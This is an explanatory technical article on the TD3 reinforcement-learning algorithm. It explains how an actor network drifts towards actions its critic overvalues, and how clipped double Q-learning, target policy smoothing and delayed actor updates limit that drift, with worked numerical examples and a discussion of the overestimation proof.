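# Clipped double Q-learning and target policy smoothing: how TD3 limits an actor's exploitation of critic errors

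## How an actor learns from a critic and comes to exploit its errors

Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It suits problems with continuous actions, such as setting the torques on a robot's joints. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced it as a modification of an earlier algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG).

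Both algorithms train two kinds of neural network together. The *actor* outputs an action for each situation, and the *critic* estimates how much reward that action will bring in the long run. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Since the estimates contain errors, the actor drifts towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. TD3 limits this drift by using the lower of two critics' estimates in the critics' training target, adding noise to the action in that target, and updating the actor less often than the critics.

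### Basic terms

At each time step the program is in a *state* s, such as the joint angles and velocities of a simulated robot. It takes an *action* a, and the environment returns a *reward* r, a single number, and a new state s′. A *policy* π is a rule that maps states to actions. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some step onwards, each multiplied by the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now.

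The *Q-function* of a policy, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It obeys the *Bellman equation*:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

According to the Bellman equation, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. The critic is a network Q(s, a) trained to approximate this value. For each observed step, the program computes a *training target* y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). The reward r is measured, but Q(s′, π(s′)) is the critic's own estimate, so an error in it carries over to the estimate for the previous state.

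A *replay buffer* and a *target network* keep this procedure stable. The replay buffer stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), and training on random batches from it breaks up the correlation between successive steps. A target network is a copy of a network that is used to compute the training targets. Each update moves the copy's weights a small fraction τ of the way towards the original's (Fujimoto and colleagues set τ to 0.005), so the targets change gradually while the critic is trained to match them.

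### The deterministic policy gradient

With a handful of possible actions, a program can read off the critic's estimate for each one and take the best. Continuous actions rule this out. As Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, pointed out, even three settings for each of seven joints in an arm give 2,187 combinations, and finding the best point on a continuous scale would take a fresh optimisation at every time step. Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training the actor to output a good action directly. The training rule comes from *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014):

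∇ᵩ J = E[ ∇ₐ Q^π(s, a) · ∇ᵩ π(s) ], with the slope ∇ₐ Q^π taken at a = π(s)

Here φ stands for the actor's weights and J for the expected return. For each state, the formula multiplies the rate at which the value changes with the actor's action by the rate at which that action changes with each weight. Training averages these products over many states and moves the weights in the resulting direction.

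The theorem concerns the true Q-function, which is unknown during training, so in practice the learned critic replaces it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes an equivalent implementation, which minimises the average of −Q(s, π(s)) over states from the replay buffer by backpropagating through the critic into the actor.

The actor learns only from the critic's slope at the actor's own action, that is, the direction in which a small change of action would raise the critic's estimate. The formula contains no reward term. Reward affects the actor only indirectly, through the training targets that shaped the critic.

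The actor's update therefore does not depend on the height of the critic's estimate, so adding 100 to the estimate for every action in a state would not change the update there. A more troublesome case is that a critic can give a perfectly accurate value for the actor's current action and still push the actor the wrong way, because its slope at that action is wrong.

Suppose, for example, that an action a is a number between −1 and 1 and its true value is −a², so the best action is 0. Suppose also that the critic's estimate is −a² + 0.5a. The critic is exactly right at a = 0, but its slope there is 0.5 instead of 0, so gradient ascent moves the actor from 0 to the critic's peak at a = 0.25. The critic's estimate rises from 0 to 0.0625, while the true value falls from 0 to −0.0625. The critic now overestimates the value of the actor's chosen action, even though its error, 0.5a, averages zero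 over the whole range of actions.

### Maximisation bias

Researchers first analysed this problem in Q-learning, an older method without an actor. Q-learning assumes that the program will next take the action with the highest estimated value, so its training target is r plus γ times the critic's largest estimate at s′. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) showed in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* that taking the largest estimate creates a systematic upward error, called *maximisation bias*, even when the critic's errors are balanced. This happens because the maximum favours estimates that are too high.

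Suppose all actions in a state have the same true value, and the estimate of each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With one action, the expected error is zero. With two, the larger error equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average has expected value zero. The difference between the errors has standard deviation 1.41, so the expected distance is about 1.13, and the expected maximum is half of that, 0.56, above the true value. With ten actions it is 1.54 above. Each estimate is unbiased, so the bias comes only from selecting the largest.

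Thrun and Schwartz showed that when errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε and all n actions are equally good, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. This is the worst case, and the bias vanishes when the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε. They therefore expected the bias to be severe in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and mild in games with few good moves.

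The bias also builds up, because each inflated target raises the estimate used in the next one. If every state had ten equally good actions with the errors above, a constant bias B would satisfy B = γ(B + 1.54), which gives about 152 at γ = 0.99. Real problems are rarely so uniform, but Thrun and Schwartz saw a similar buildup. In one version of their simulated robot task, the largest final reward was 1, and the learned values often exceeded their correct targets by 10 or more.

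The maximum over estimated action values can be too high even when the estimates are fitted to noise-free data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted polynomials to the exact values of ten equally good actions, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. The largest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but overestimated more between samples. They also proved that if the errors over m equally good actions sum to zero and have mean square C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whether or not the errors are independent.

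This result matters for neural networks, whose errors come mostly from generalising between data points and are far from independent. A uniform overestimate does no harm by itself, as van Hasselt and colleagues noted, because it preserves the ranking of actions. Overestimates do harm when they differ between states and actions and so misrank them.

### Choosing with one estimate, valuing with another

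The maximum uses the same estimates both to choose an action and to value it. To remedy this, *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) keeps two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on separate experience. To build a target for Q₁, it finds the action with the highest value under Q₁ and then uses Q₂'s value for that action. For Q₂ the roles swap. In the example of ten equal actions, the choice still falls on whichever action Q₁ overestimates most, but the bias of 1.54 disappears because the error in Q₂ is independent of that choice and averages zero.

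When the actions are not equally good, the method can instead underestimate the value of the best action, because Q₁ sometimes selects an inferior action and Q₂ estimates that action's value without bias.

Van Hasselt tested the idea on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets that each lose about 5 cents on average and an option to stop playing, worth $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, with a discount of 0.95 and a standard learning rate, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so a player who trusted those values would keep betting forever. Decaying the learning rate more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, which was still far too high. Double Q-learning came close to the correct values much sooner, without significant underestimation.

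Double DQN applies the idea to neural networks. DQN, the deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network as critic, and it learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN already has a second set of weights in its target network, so van Hasselt and colleagues let the current network choose the action and the target network estimate its value. In the six games they examined, DQN's estimates ended well above the discounted reward its final policy collected, and in two extreme cases its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate, and its learning was more stable.

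However, the separation is incomplete because the target network is an older copy of the network that chooses the action, so the two share many of their errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) states that Double DQN only partly reduces the bias.

### DDPG and its feedback loop

DDPG, which Lillicrap and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2015, joins the deterministic policy gradient to the replay buffer and target networks of DQN. At each time step the program

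- takes the actor's action plus some exploration noise, and stores the transition in the replay buffer;
- draws a random batch of stored transitions and computes the target y = r + γ Q′(s′, π′(s′)) for each, where Q′ and π′ are the target copies of critic and actor;
- moves the critic towards those targets;
- moves the actor up the critic's slope;
- nudges both target copies towards the current networks.

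With a single set of hyperparameters, DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks, from balancing a pole to walking. Lillicrap and colleagues knew that Q-learning tends to overestimate values and compared DDPG's estimates with the returns it obtained in test episodes. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, though the policies were still good.

DDPG takes no maximum over actions, but it is still subject to maximisation bias because the actor performs gradient ascent on the critic, which is a slow, local search for the action with the highest estimate. An error in one state can then spread to earlier ones. Suppose that in some state s′ the critic overrates an action close to the one the actor currently outputs. The gradient points towards that action, so the actor moves there, and the target copy of the actor follows over the next few hundred updates. From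 then on, every stored transition that ends in s′ receives a target containing the inflated estimate, so the critic raises its values for the actions that lead to s′. In those earlier states the gradient now favours these actions, and the actor shifts again.

Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces the action. They also adapted the Double DQN remedy by having the current actor choose the action and the target critic value it. This helped little because the actor changes slowly, so the current and target networks are too similar to give independent estimates.

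New experience is the main limit on the loop. Once the actor outputs the overrated action, the program performs it (with exploration noise) and records the actual reward, and training the critic on those records lowers the estimate. This correction can come too late if the actor changes faster than data accumulate, or be too weak because the new targets include value estimates for later states, which may also be inflated.

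### What exploitation means here

*Exploitation of critic errors* occurs when gradient ascent on the critic moves the actor towards actions that the critic values too highly. (This differs from the other sense of "exploitation" in reinforcement learning, which is acting on what a program has already learned instead of exploring.) Often the actor reaches a *spurious peak*, a local maximum of the critic over actions that the true value function lacks. Fujimoto and colleagues worried in particular about narrow peaks, because an actor that outputs a single exact action can fit them closely. The measurable result is *overestimation*, in which the critic's estimates are on average higher than the true value of the current policy. In *underestimation*, they are on average lower.

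Discussions of such systems often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

Like any network trained on limited data, the critic will be wrong somewhere, whether or not an actor is trained to maximize its output. An error may do little harm if no policy moves towards the actions it affects.

Training also moves the actor towards the places where the critic is wrong. An experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, helps separate this effect from critic error alone. They trained critics with target networks that updated at three speeds, including τ = 1, which is equivalent to having no target network. When the policy was fixed, the value estimates settled similarly at every speed, although τ = 1 made them more volatile. When the policy also learned from the critic, fast-updating targets produced wildly diverging estimates. The critic's errors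 therefore led to divergence only when combined with an actor that climbed the critic's estimates. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a changing policy also changes the values that the critic has to estimate.

The mechanism above does not require the actor to represent the critic's approval as a goal and act to obtain it. The actor in DDPG or TD3 is a small network (two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments) that takes in a state and puts out an action. It never receives the critic's estimate as an input, and after training it runs without a critic. The estimate affects the actor only through updates to its weights during training. A program that searched, while running, for the plan an evaluator would rate highest would be a different kind of system, and one would have to show separately that results about TD3 apply to it. Measurements of return,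 and of the gap between estimated and true value, are evidence about the critic's errors and the actor's movement towards them, but they cannot establish whether the actor has a goal.

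## The three changes TD3 makes, step by step

TD3 keeps DDPG's training loop, including the replay buffer and the slowly updated target networks, but changes the critics' training target and the frequency of actor updates. It uses six networks: an actor π, two critics Q₁ and Q₂, and a target copy of each (π′, Q₁′ and Q₂′). The two critics have the same architecture but start from different random weights.

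### One full iteration

Training opens with a stretch of purely exploratory actions, so that the early data do not depend on the actor's starting weights. Fujimoto and colleagues used 10,000 such time steps on HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated robots whose episodes have a fixed length, and 1,000 on their other tasks. After that, TD3 does the following at every time step:

1. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the actor's output, performs the resulting action, and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer.
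2. It draws 100 stored transitions at random.
3. For each one, it computes a noisy target action: ã = clip(π′(s′) + ε, lowest action, highest action), where ε = clip(N(0, σ), −c, c), with σ = 0.2 and c = 0.5.
4. It computes one training target: y = r + γ · min(Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã)), with γ = 0.99.
5. It moves both critics one gradient step towards y, reducing the average squared difference between y and each critic's estimate Q(s, a).
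6. On every second time step (d = 2), it moves the actor up the slope of Q₁ and moves all three target copies a fraction τ = 0.005 of the way towards the current networks.

The function clip(x, low, high) returns x when x lies between the two bounds and the nearer bound otherwise. The inner clip keeps the noisy action close to the target actor's output. At σ = 0.2, it changes only noise draws more than 2.5 standard deviations from zero, about 1.2% of them. The outer clip keeps the action inside the range the robot's motors allow, typically −1 to 1, because the critics' estimates for impossible actions would only add error.

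When an episode ends in failure, such as a fall, no future reward remains, so the target is just r. If the episode ends only because it reached its time limit, the target still includes the term for future value, because the robot could have carried on.

*The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics* (2025) still uses the same noise, clip and delay settings to control simulated flows. The algorithm in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also still computes its targets from the lower of two target critics' values at an action with clipped noise added.

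### One training target in numbers

In this example, all the numbers are invented. A robot has two motors, each accepting values from −1 to 1, and a stored transition has reward r = 1.2.

At the new state s′ the target actor outputs (0.30, 0.90). The program draws noise of (−0.56, 0.17) and clips it to (−0.50, 0.17). The sum is (−0.20, 1.07), which the outer clip turns into (−0.20, 1.00). Suppose the target critics estimate the value of that action as Q₁′ = 52.0 and Q₂′ = 48.5. The lower estimate is 48.5, so

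y = 1.2 + 0.99 × 48.5 = 49.2.

Both critics now move towards 49.2. If Q₁ currently estimates the stored action at 50.0 and Q₂ estimates it at 47.0, the update lowers Q₁'s estimate and raises Q₂'s. With a single critic and no minimum, as in DDPG, the update would have used 52.0 and produced a target of 52.7, so the same transition would have raised Q₁'s estimate instead of lowering it.

### Clipped double Q-learning

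Fujimoto and colleagues chose the minimum of the two critics' estimates after two milder remedies proved inadequate. One, the Double DQN counterpart described above, helped little because the current and target networks were too similar. At τ = 0.005, a target copy closes half its distance to a stationary network in about 138 target updates, which is a short lag for an actor that moves by small gradient steps.

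The other remedy was van Hasselt's original Double Q-learning with a full second pair of networks. Actor π₁ climbs Q₁, actor π₂ climbs Q₂, and each critic's target takes its value from the opposite critic:

y₁ = r + γ Q₂′(s′, π₁(s′))
y₂ = r + γ Q₁′(s′, π₂(s′))

If the two critics' errors were independent, evaluating π₁'s actions with Q₂ would remove the bias that comes from training π₁ to maximize Q₁. It reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it, which Fujimoto and colleagues attribute to shared data and shared targets. Both critics learn from the same replay buffer, so they lack data about the same actions and extrapolate from the same nearby examples. Each critic is also used to compute the other's targets, so an overestimate in Q₂ enters Q₁ at the preceding state, and from there enters Q₂'s targets one state earlier. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation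 via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) similarly argues that critics in a group cannot be fully independent if each is to benefit from the others' estimates.

As a result, Q₂ sometimes gives π₁'s action an even higher value than Q₁ does. Because π₁ is trained to maximize Q₁, Q₁ probably already overestimates that action, and Q₂ overestimates it more. TD3 therefore caps Q₂'s estimate at Q₁'s, which amounts to taking the lower of the two. This cap is the "clipping" in "clipped double Q-learning" and is separate from the clipping of the noise. The resulting target never exceeds the one Q₁ alone would produce.

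To save computation, TD3 then drops the second actor and trains both critics on the same target. If Q₂′ is higher than Q₁′ at the target action, the update is the standard one. If Q₂′ is lower, Fujimoto and colleagues take this as a sign that Q₁′ overestimates, so TD3 uses the lower value in the target. But Q₂′ may itself be too low, in which case the minimum puts an underestimate into the target. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this risk because they considered underestimation less harmful than overestimation.

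The shortcut also makes the two critics less independent than the cross-valued pair, because they train on the same batches and targets and differ only in their starting weights. Where data are plentiful, they should come to agree, so taking the minimum changes little. The minimum matters for actions with few data, where the two networks generalise differently. It does not remove an error that both critics share. With a discount factor of 0.99, if both overestimate an action by 5, the target is too high by 4.95.

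Later researchers tried to keep the critics from becoming too similar. In the 2022 work on ensembles, each critic draws its own batches from the shared buffer. *Decorrelated Double Q-learning* (2020) adds a term to the training loss that penalises correlation between the two critics' estimates.

Taking the minimum also favours states whose values the critics estimate more accurately. Suppose two states have the same true value, but the critics' errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. If the errors are independent and normal, the expected minimum is 0.56 below the true value in the first state and 1.69 below it in the second. Actions leading to the first state therefore get higher value estimates, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider a benefit because it makes policy updates safer.

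### The actor still climbs one critic

TD3 uses the minimum only in the training target. The actor's update uses only the slope of Q₁. OpenAI's tutorial *Twin Delayed DDPG* describes this step as "pretty much unchanged from DDPG".

Suppose the true value of action 0.4 at some state s′ is 50. Q₁ has a spurious peak there and estimates 60, while Q₂ estimates 51. If the actor starts on the slope of that peak, it climbs to 0.4 as it would in DDPG. But once the target networks have caught up with the current networks, transitions that end in s′ receive a target built from 51 instead of 60. The resulting error in the values of the states before s′ is about 1, compared with about 10 in DDPG.

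Taking the minimum therefore stops an overestimate from spreading back to the values of earlier states, but it doesn't stop the actor from moving towards the overestimated action. At s′, the actor keeps outputting 0.4 until new experience corrects Q₁.

Updating the actor with Q₁ alone also makes Q₂ a useful check on Q₁. The update favors actions that Q₁ overrates, and Q₂'s errors affect it only to the extent that they resemble Q₁'s or have entered Q₁ through the shared targets. Q₂ is therefore less likely than Q₁ to overestimate the value of the action the actor chooses.

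The actor follows only the critic's slope, so taking the minimum helps the actor when it lowers the targets of overrated actions by more than those of neighbouring actions.

Some variants of TD3 change this step. FastTD3, a version for massively parallel simulation, keeps the target noise and delayed actor updates, but according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its actor is trained to maximize an aggregate of the critics' estimates.

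### Target policy smoothing

With a deterministic actor, the target depends on the critic's estimate at a single point. If the critic has a narrow spurious peak there, the whole error enters the target. TD3's answer is to train the critic on the average value of a small region around the target action:

y = r + γ E[ Q′(s′, π′(s′) + ε) ]

Calculating this average exactly would take a lot of computation, so TD3 draws one value of ε per transition instead. Because the critic minimises squared error over many batches, its estimates settle near the average.

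Fujimoto and colleagues compare the smoothed target to that of SARSA, an older algorithm named for the quantities it uses (state, action, reward, state, action). Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate, while SARSA's uses the estimate for the action the program actually takes next, including any random exploration. For a robot that never makes a wrong step, the shortest route along a ledge runs right at the edge. If its steps vary at random, some of them end in a fall. SARSA's estimate for the edge route includes those falls, so a route further in can come out ahead. Policies learned this way tend to be safer because the learning favors actions that still work when slightly disturbed. In TD3 the disturbance is artificial, and its standard deviation of 0.2 is unrelated to the 0.1 the program uses when it explores.

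Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, published a closely related idea at about the same time. Instead of valuing exactly action a, their Q-function gives the expected return of drawing an action from a normal distribution centred on a:

Q̃(s, a) = E[ Q(s, a + ε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, Σ)

Q̃ is the original function averaged over nearby actions. Nachum and colleagues train a network to approximate Q̃ directly, and their actor learns to maximize it. TD3 instead applies the smoothing inside the target, at the next state s′, and its actor learns to maximize Q₁ without any added noise. Smoothing in TD3 therefore reduces how much a spurious peak in the critic at s′ affects the values of the states before s′, but does not remove the peak itself. Smoothing the target makes the critic as a whole smoother only indirectly.

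#### How much of a peak survives

The size of the reduction follows from a short calculation. Suppose the critic's error at s′ is a bump of height 10 and width w, so that at distance x from its centre it adds

10 · exp(−x² / 2w²)

to the estimate. Suppose also that the target actor outputs the action at the centre. Without noise, the target contains the full error of 10 (before discounting). With noise of standard deviation σ, multiplying the bump by the normal density and integrating gives an average error of

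10w / √(w² + σ²).

With smoothing noise of standard deviation σ = 0.2, a bump of height 10 and width 0.05 in the critic's error adds 10 × 0.05 / √0.0425 ≈ 2.4 to the smoothed value estimate, while a bump of the same height and width 0.5 adds 10 × 0.5 / √0.29 ≈ 9.3. Smoothing therefore removes about three quarters of the narrow error but only about 7% of the broad one. Clipping the noise at ±0.5 hardly changes these figures.

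The formula is for an action with one component. With k components and a bump equally wide in all of them, the fraction that survives is raised to the power k. More of the bump survives when the actor outputs the highest permitted value, because half of all draws push the action past the limit and the outer clip brings it back to the peak.

| Width of the bump | One component, mid-range | One component, at the limit | Eight components, mid-range |
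|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 6.2 | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

Smoothing therefore reduces narrow peaks much less at the edge of the action range than in the middle. With many motors, it also weakens fairly broad bumps if they are limited in every direction. An error that extends across most of the action range stays in the target however many motors there are.

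Averaging lowers the bump in the error but also widens it, and the area beneath it stays the same. In the narrow case, an action 0.2 from the centre had an error of 0.003 before averaging. If the target actor outputs that action, the error after averaging is 1.5. Smoothing makes the target less sensitive to the actor's exact action, but it also brings in some error from nearby actions.

#### True peaks and the value of a noisy policy

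Target policy smoothing also shrinks real narrow peaks, where one precise action is much better than its neighbours, from 10 to 2.4, just as it shrinks erroneous ones. Threading a needle might have such a value function. The critic then undervalues the states from which the precise action is available, which weakens the training signal for the actor to reach them.

*Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) drops smoothing from its version of TD3 because the noise might hide important differences where nearby actions can have very different values. Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on whether the narrow peaks in a given critic are mostly errors, and the method cannot test this. It instead assumes that similar actions in the task should have similar value, as Fujimoto and colleagues state.

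Smoothing also changes what the critic estimates. A perfectly trained TD3 critic would give the value of a policy that adds noise at every later step, whereas the finished actor runs without noise. Nachum and colleagues proved a result that helps to measure the difference: as the variance of the noise grows, the blurred value changes at half the rate of its own curvature (the second derivative with respect to the action). For small noise, then,

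Q̃ ≈ Q + ½σ² · Q″.

Curvature is negative at the top of a peak, so noise in the action lowers the average value there, and lowers it more when the peak is sharp. The true value function in the earlier example, −a², has curvature −2, and noise with σ = 0.2 lowers its average value at the best action, a = 0, by 0.04. If the same loss occurred at every later step, the correct critic value would be 0.99 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 3.96 below the value of the noiseless actor.

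This gap is separate from the downward bias of the minimum and would exist even with a single perfect critic. Comparing TD3's estimates with the returns of its noiseless actor measures both effects together. Where the surface curves upwards, noise raises the value instead, but an actor that has climbed to a peak is not usually in such a region.

### Delayed updates

Taking the minimum and adding noise both change the training target. The third modification changes when updates happen, because small errors in a critic accumulate.

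The Bellman equation holds exactly only for the true Q-function. A learned critic always leaves some mismatch, the *temporal-difference error* (TD error) δ, which is the difference between the target and the estimate. For a step from state s₀ to state s₁,

Q(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γ E[ Q(s₁, a₁) ] − δ₀.

The estimate Q(s₁, a₁) obeys the same equation with its own error δ₁. Substituting it in, and repeating for every later step, gives

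Q(s₀, a₀) = E[ (r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + … ].

The critic's estimate therefore equals the expected return minus the expected discounted sum of all future TD errors δ. A negative δ means the estimate is above its target, and subtracting it raises the total.

With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of errors covers many steps. If the critic's estimate were 0.1 above its target at every step, it would exceed the true value by 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. Errors that vary independently around zero partly cancel, but if each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 / √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.7, still seven times that of a single step. Each gradient step reduces the TD error only on its own batch of 100 transitions, and errors elsewhere in the state space may not shrink.

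An actor trained on such a critic follows gradients that partly reflect this accumulated error. In the Hopper experiment described above, value estimates diverged under fast-updating targets only when the actor was also learning. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the actor should update only after the critic has reduced its error. Delaying the actor also keeps it from repeating the same mistake over several updates against a critic that has barely changed. Convergence proofs for actor-critic methods with linear critics often require a similar arrangement, in which the critic learns faster than the actor.

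The published setting is a weak form of this idea. With d = 2, the critics train on only one extra batch of 100 transitions between actor updates, which is far too little to bring them close to convergence. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a larger d to limit error accumulation better. But for a fair comparison with other algorithms, they trained the critics only once per time step, so a large d would have left the actor with too few updates to learn. Even at d = 2, the actor gets only about half a million updates in a million time steps.

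The delay also slows the target networks, because TD3 updates them on the same schedule as the actor. A target copy that closes half its distance to a stationary network in 138 target updates needs about 277 critic updates. The critics' targets therefore change half as fast as they would without the delay, which may account for part of any benefit. OpenAI similarly explains that each policy update changes the critics' target, and that updating the policy less often damps the resulting swings.

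Delaying the actor's updates helps only with errors that the critics would soon correct anyway. If Q₁ has a spurious peak that persists over thousands of updates, perhaps because the buffer holds no data near it, an actor that updates half as often still reaches the peak, but later.

### The minimum in Soft Actor-Critic

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) appeared at about the same time as TD3 and later took over its minimum. SAC's actor is random: for each state it outputs the mean and the spread of a distribution, and the program draws its action from there. Training rewards the actor for return and also for *entropy*, a measure of how random its actions are, weighted by a factor α called the temperature. The revised version by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, crediting Fujimoto and colleagues.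 Its training target is

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ], with a′ drawn from the current policy π.

The last term is the entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC could learn to control even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using one critic, but that two critics made training considerably faster, especially on the harder tasks.

SAC also uses the minimum in the actor's update, which TD3 does not. In the example where Q₁ estimates 60 and Q₂ estimates 51 at action 0.4, SAC's actor would use the value 51 and follow Q₂'s slope. A spurious peak in only one critic loses most of its influence on the actor, as well as on the value estimates of earlier states, but a peak that both critics share keeps its full influence.

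SAC adds no separate noise to the target action. The next action a′ is already drawn at random from the policy, so over many updates the target averages the critics' estimates across the policy's own spread. According to the *Soft Actor-Critic* page of OpenAI's tutorial, that randomness is enough to produce an effect similar to TD3's smoothing. *OffCon$^3$* (2021), a comparison of the two algorithms, notes that SAC gets its smoothing by default because the entropy bonus keeps the spread above zero.

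TD3's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every state throughout training, whereas SAC learns its spread state by state, so SAC's protection against narrow peaks varies. If SAC's policy is treated as a normal distribution with a spread of 0.05, then by the formula above, a bump of height 10 and width 0.05 would still contribute 7.1 of its height to the target, compared with 2.4 under TD3's noise. Haarnoja and colleagues adjust α automatically to hold the average entropy near a chosen level, but the spread in a particular state can still become small.

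SAC's critic estimates the value of a policy that the agent actually follows. The same random policy is used in the target, collects the data and is improved by the actor's update. The agent switches to the mean action only at test time. TD3 involves three versions of its policy: the noiseless actor that it trains and finally runs, the version with noise of 0.1 that gathers experience, and the version with noise of 0.2 whose value the critics learn.

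Some newer designs leave out both the minimum and the target noise. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) calls them heuristics and deliberately omits them. It trains several actors alongside several critics that take a representation of the actor as input, and picks one critic at random for each actor update.

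## What can be proved about overestimation and underestimation

The numerical examples so far used invented critic errors, but Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one update of a deterministic actor leaves the critic overestimating the value of the new policy. These conditions are plausible for DDPG's single critic but less plausible for TD3, because taking the minimum lowers its critics' estimates.

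### The overestimation proof

Let π be the current policy, Q^π its true value function and Q the critic. From π, take two steps of equal length in the space of the actor's weights. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to a policy π_c. The other follows the gradient of the true value function and leads to a policy π_t. Training can only produce π_c, because it has no access to Q^π. The proof connects the two policies through three inequalities, where E is an average over the states that π visits:

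1. E[Q(s, π_c(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_t(s))]. The gradient is the direction of steepest ascent, so no other short step of the same length raises the critic's estimate more.
2. E[Q^π(s, π_t(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_c(s))]. The same reasoning applies to the true value function and its own gradient.
3. E[Q(s, π_t(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_t(s))]. This one is an assumption: on average, the critic does not underestimate the policy that the true gradient would have produced.

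Together they form a chain:

E[Q(s, π_c(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_t(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_t(s))] ≥ E[Q^π(s, π_c(s))].

The left end is the critic's estimate for the updated policy and the right end is the true value, so the critic overestimates.

In the earlier example, the true value is −a² and the critic is −a² + 0.5a. If the actor outputs a = 0.1, the true slope is −0.2 and the critic's slope is 0.3, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. A step of 0.01 along the critic's gradient takes the actor to 0.11, and a step of the same size along the true gradient takes it to 0.09. The four terms of the chain are then 0.0429, 0.0369, −0.0081 and −0.0121.

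### What the proof requires

The step has to be short because a gradient describes a surface only near the current point. A long step could overshoot a peak, and inequalities 1 and 2 might then not hold.

The proof also requires the two steps to have equal length. An ordinary gradient step is longer where the slope is steeper, so a critic that is too flat would move the actor less than the true gradient does. For ordinary gradient steps, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stricter assumption, that the critic's average estimate is exactly right for every policy on a short stretch from π towards π_t. Their experiments match neither version of the proof exactly, because they train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately.

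In the proof, the true value is the value of taking the new action once and then following the old policy. The result also covers only one update. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that small overestimates may grow over many updates, but they do not prove it.

The proof of overestimation depends mainly on inequality 3. Subtracting 1 from the example's critic at every action leaves its slope unchanged, so the actor still moves to 0.11, but the critic's estimate there is now −0.957, far below the true −0.012. The inequality can also fail when the critic is exact at the actor's current action. If the true value rises as 0.7a near a = 0 and the critic rises only as 0.2a, then after a step of 0.01 the estimate is 0.002 and the true value is 0.007.

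The proof therefore does not settle the sign of the bias in a critic made pessimistic. Something useful survives without inequality 3, though. Adding inequalities 1 and 2 and rearranging gives

E[Q(s, π_c(s)) − Q^π(s, π_c(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, π_t(s)) − Q^π(s, π_t(s))].

The critic's error is at least as high at the policy reached by following the critic's gradient as at the policy the true gradient would have produced. In the lowered example, the errors are −0.945 at 0.11 and −0.955 at 0.09. The critic underestimates both actions, but it underestimates the worse one, 0.11, less, and the actor still moves the wrong way. Pessimism can remove overestimation on average while the actor continues to exploit critic errors.

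### The minimum as a penalty on disagreement

The minimum of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them:

min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2.

The minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. In the earlier example of a training target, the critics' estimates were 52.0 and 48.5. Their average is 50.25 and half the gap is 1.75, and subtracting gives 48.5, the lower estimate. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, point out that half the gap between two numbers is also their standard deviation. The minimum is therefore the critics' average minus one standard deviation. If the estimate is written as "average minus β times the standard deviation", β is a *pessimism level*, and clipped double Q-learning sets it to 1.

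The size of the penalty depends on how often the critics disagree. Suppose both are unbiased, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The difference between the errors then has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average gap is 2σ√((1 − ρ)/π). Half of that is the expected shortfall of the minimum:

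E[min(Q₁, Q₂)] = true value − σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

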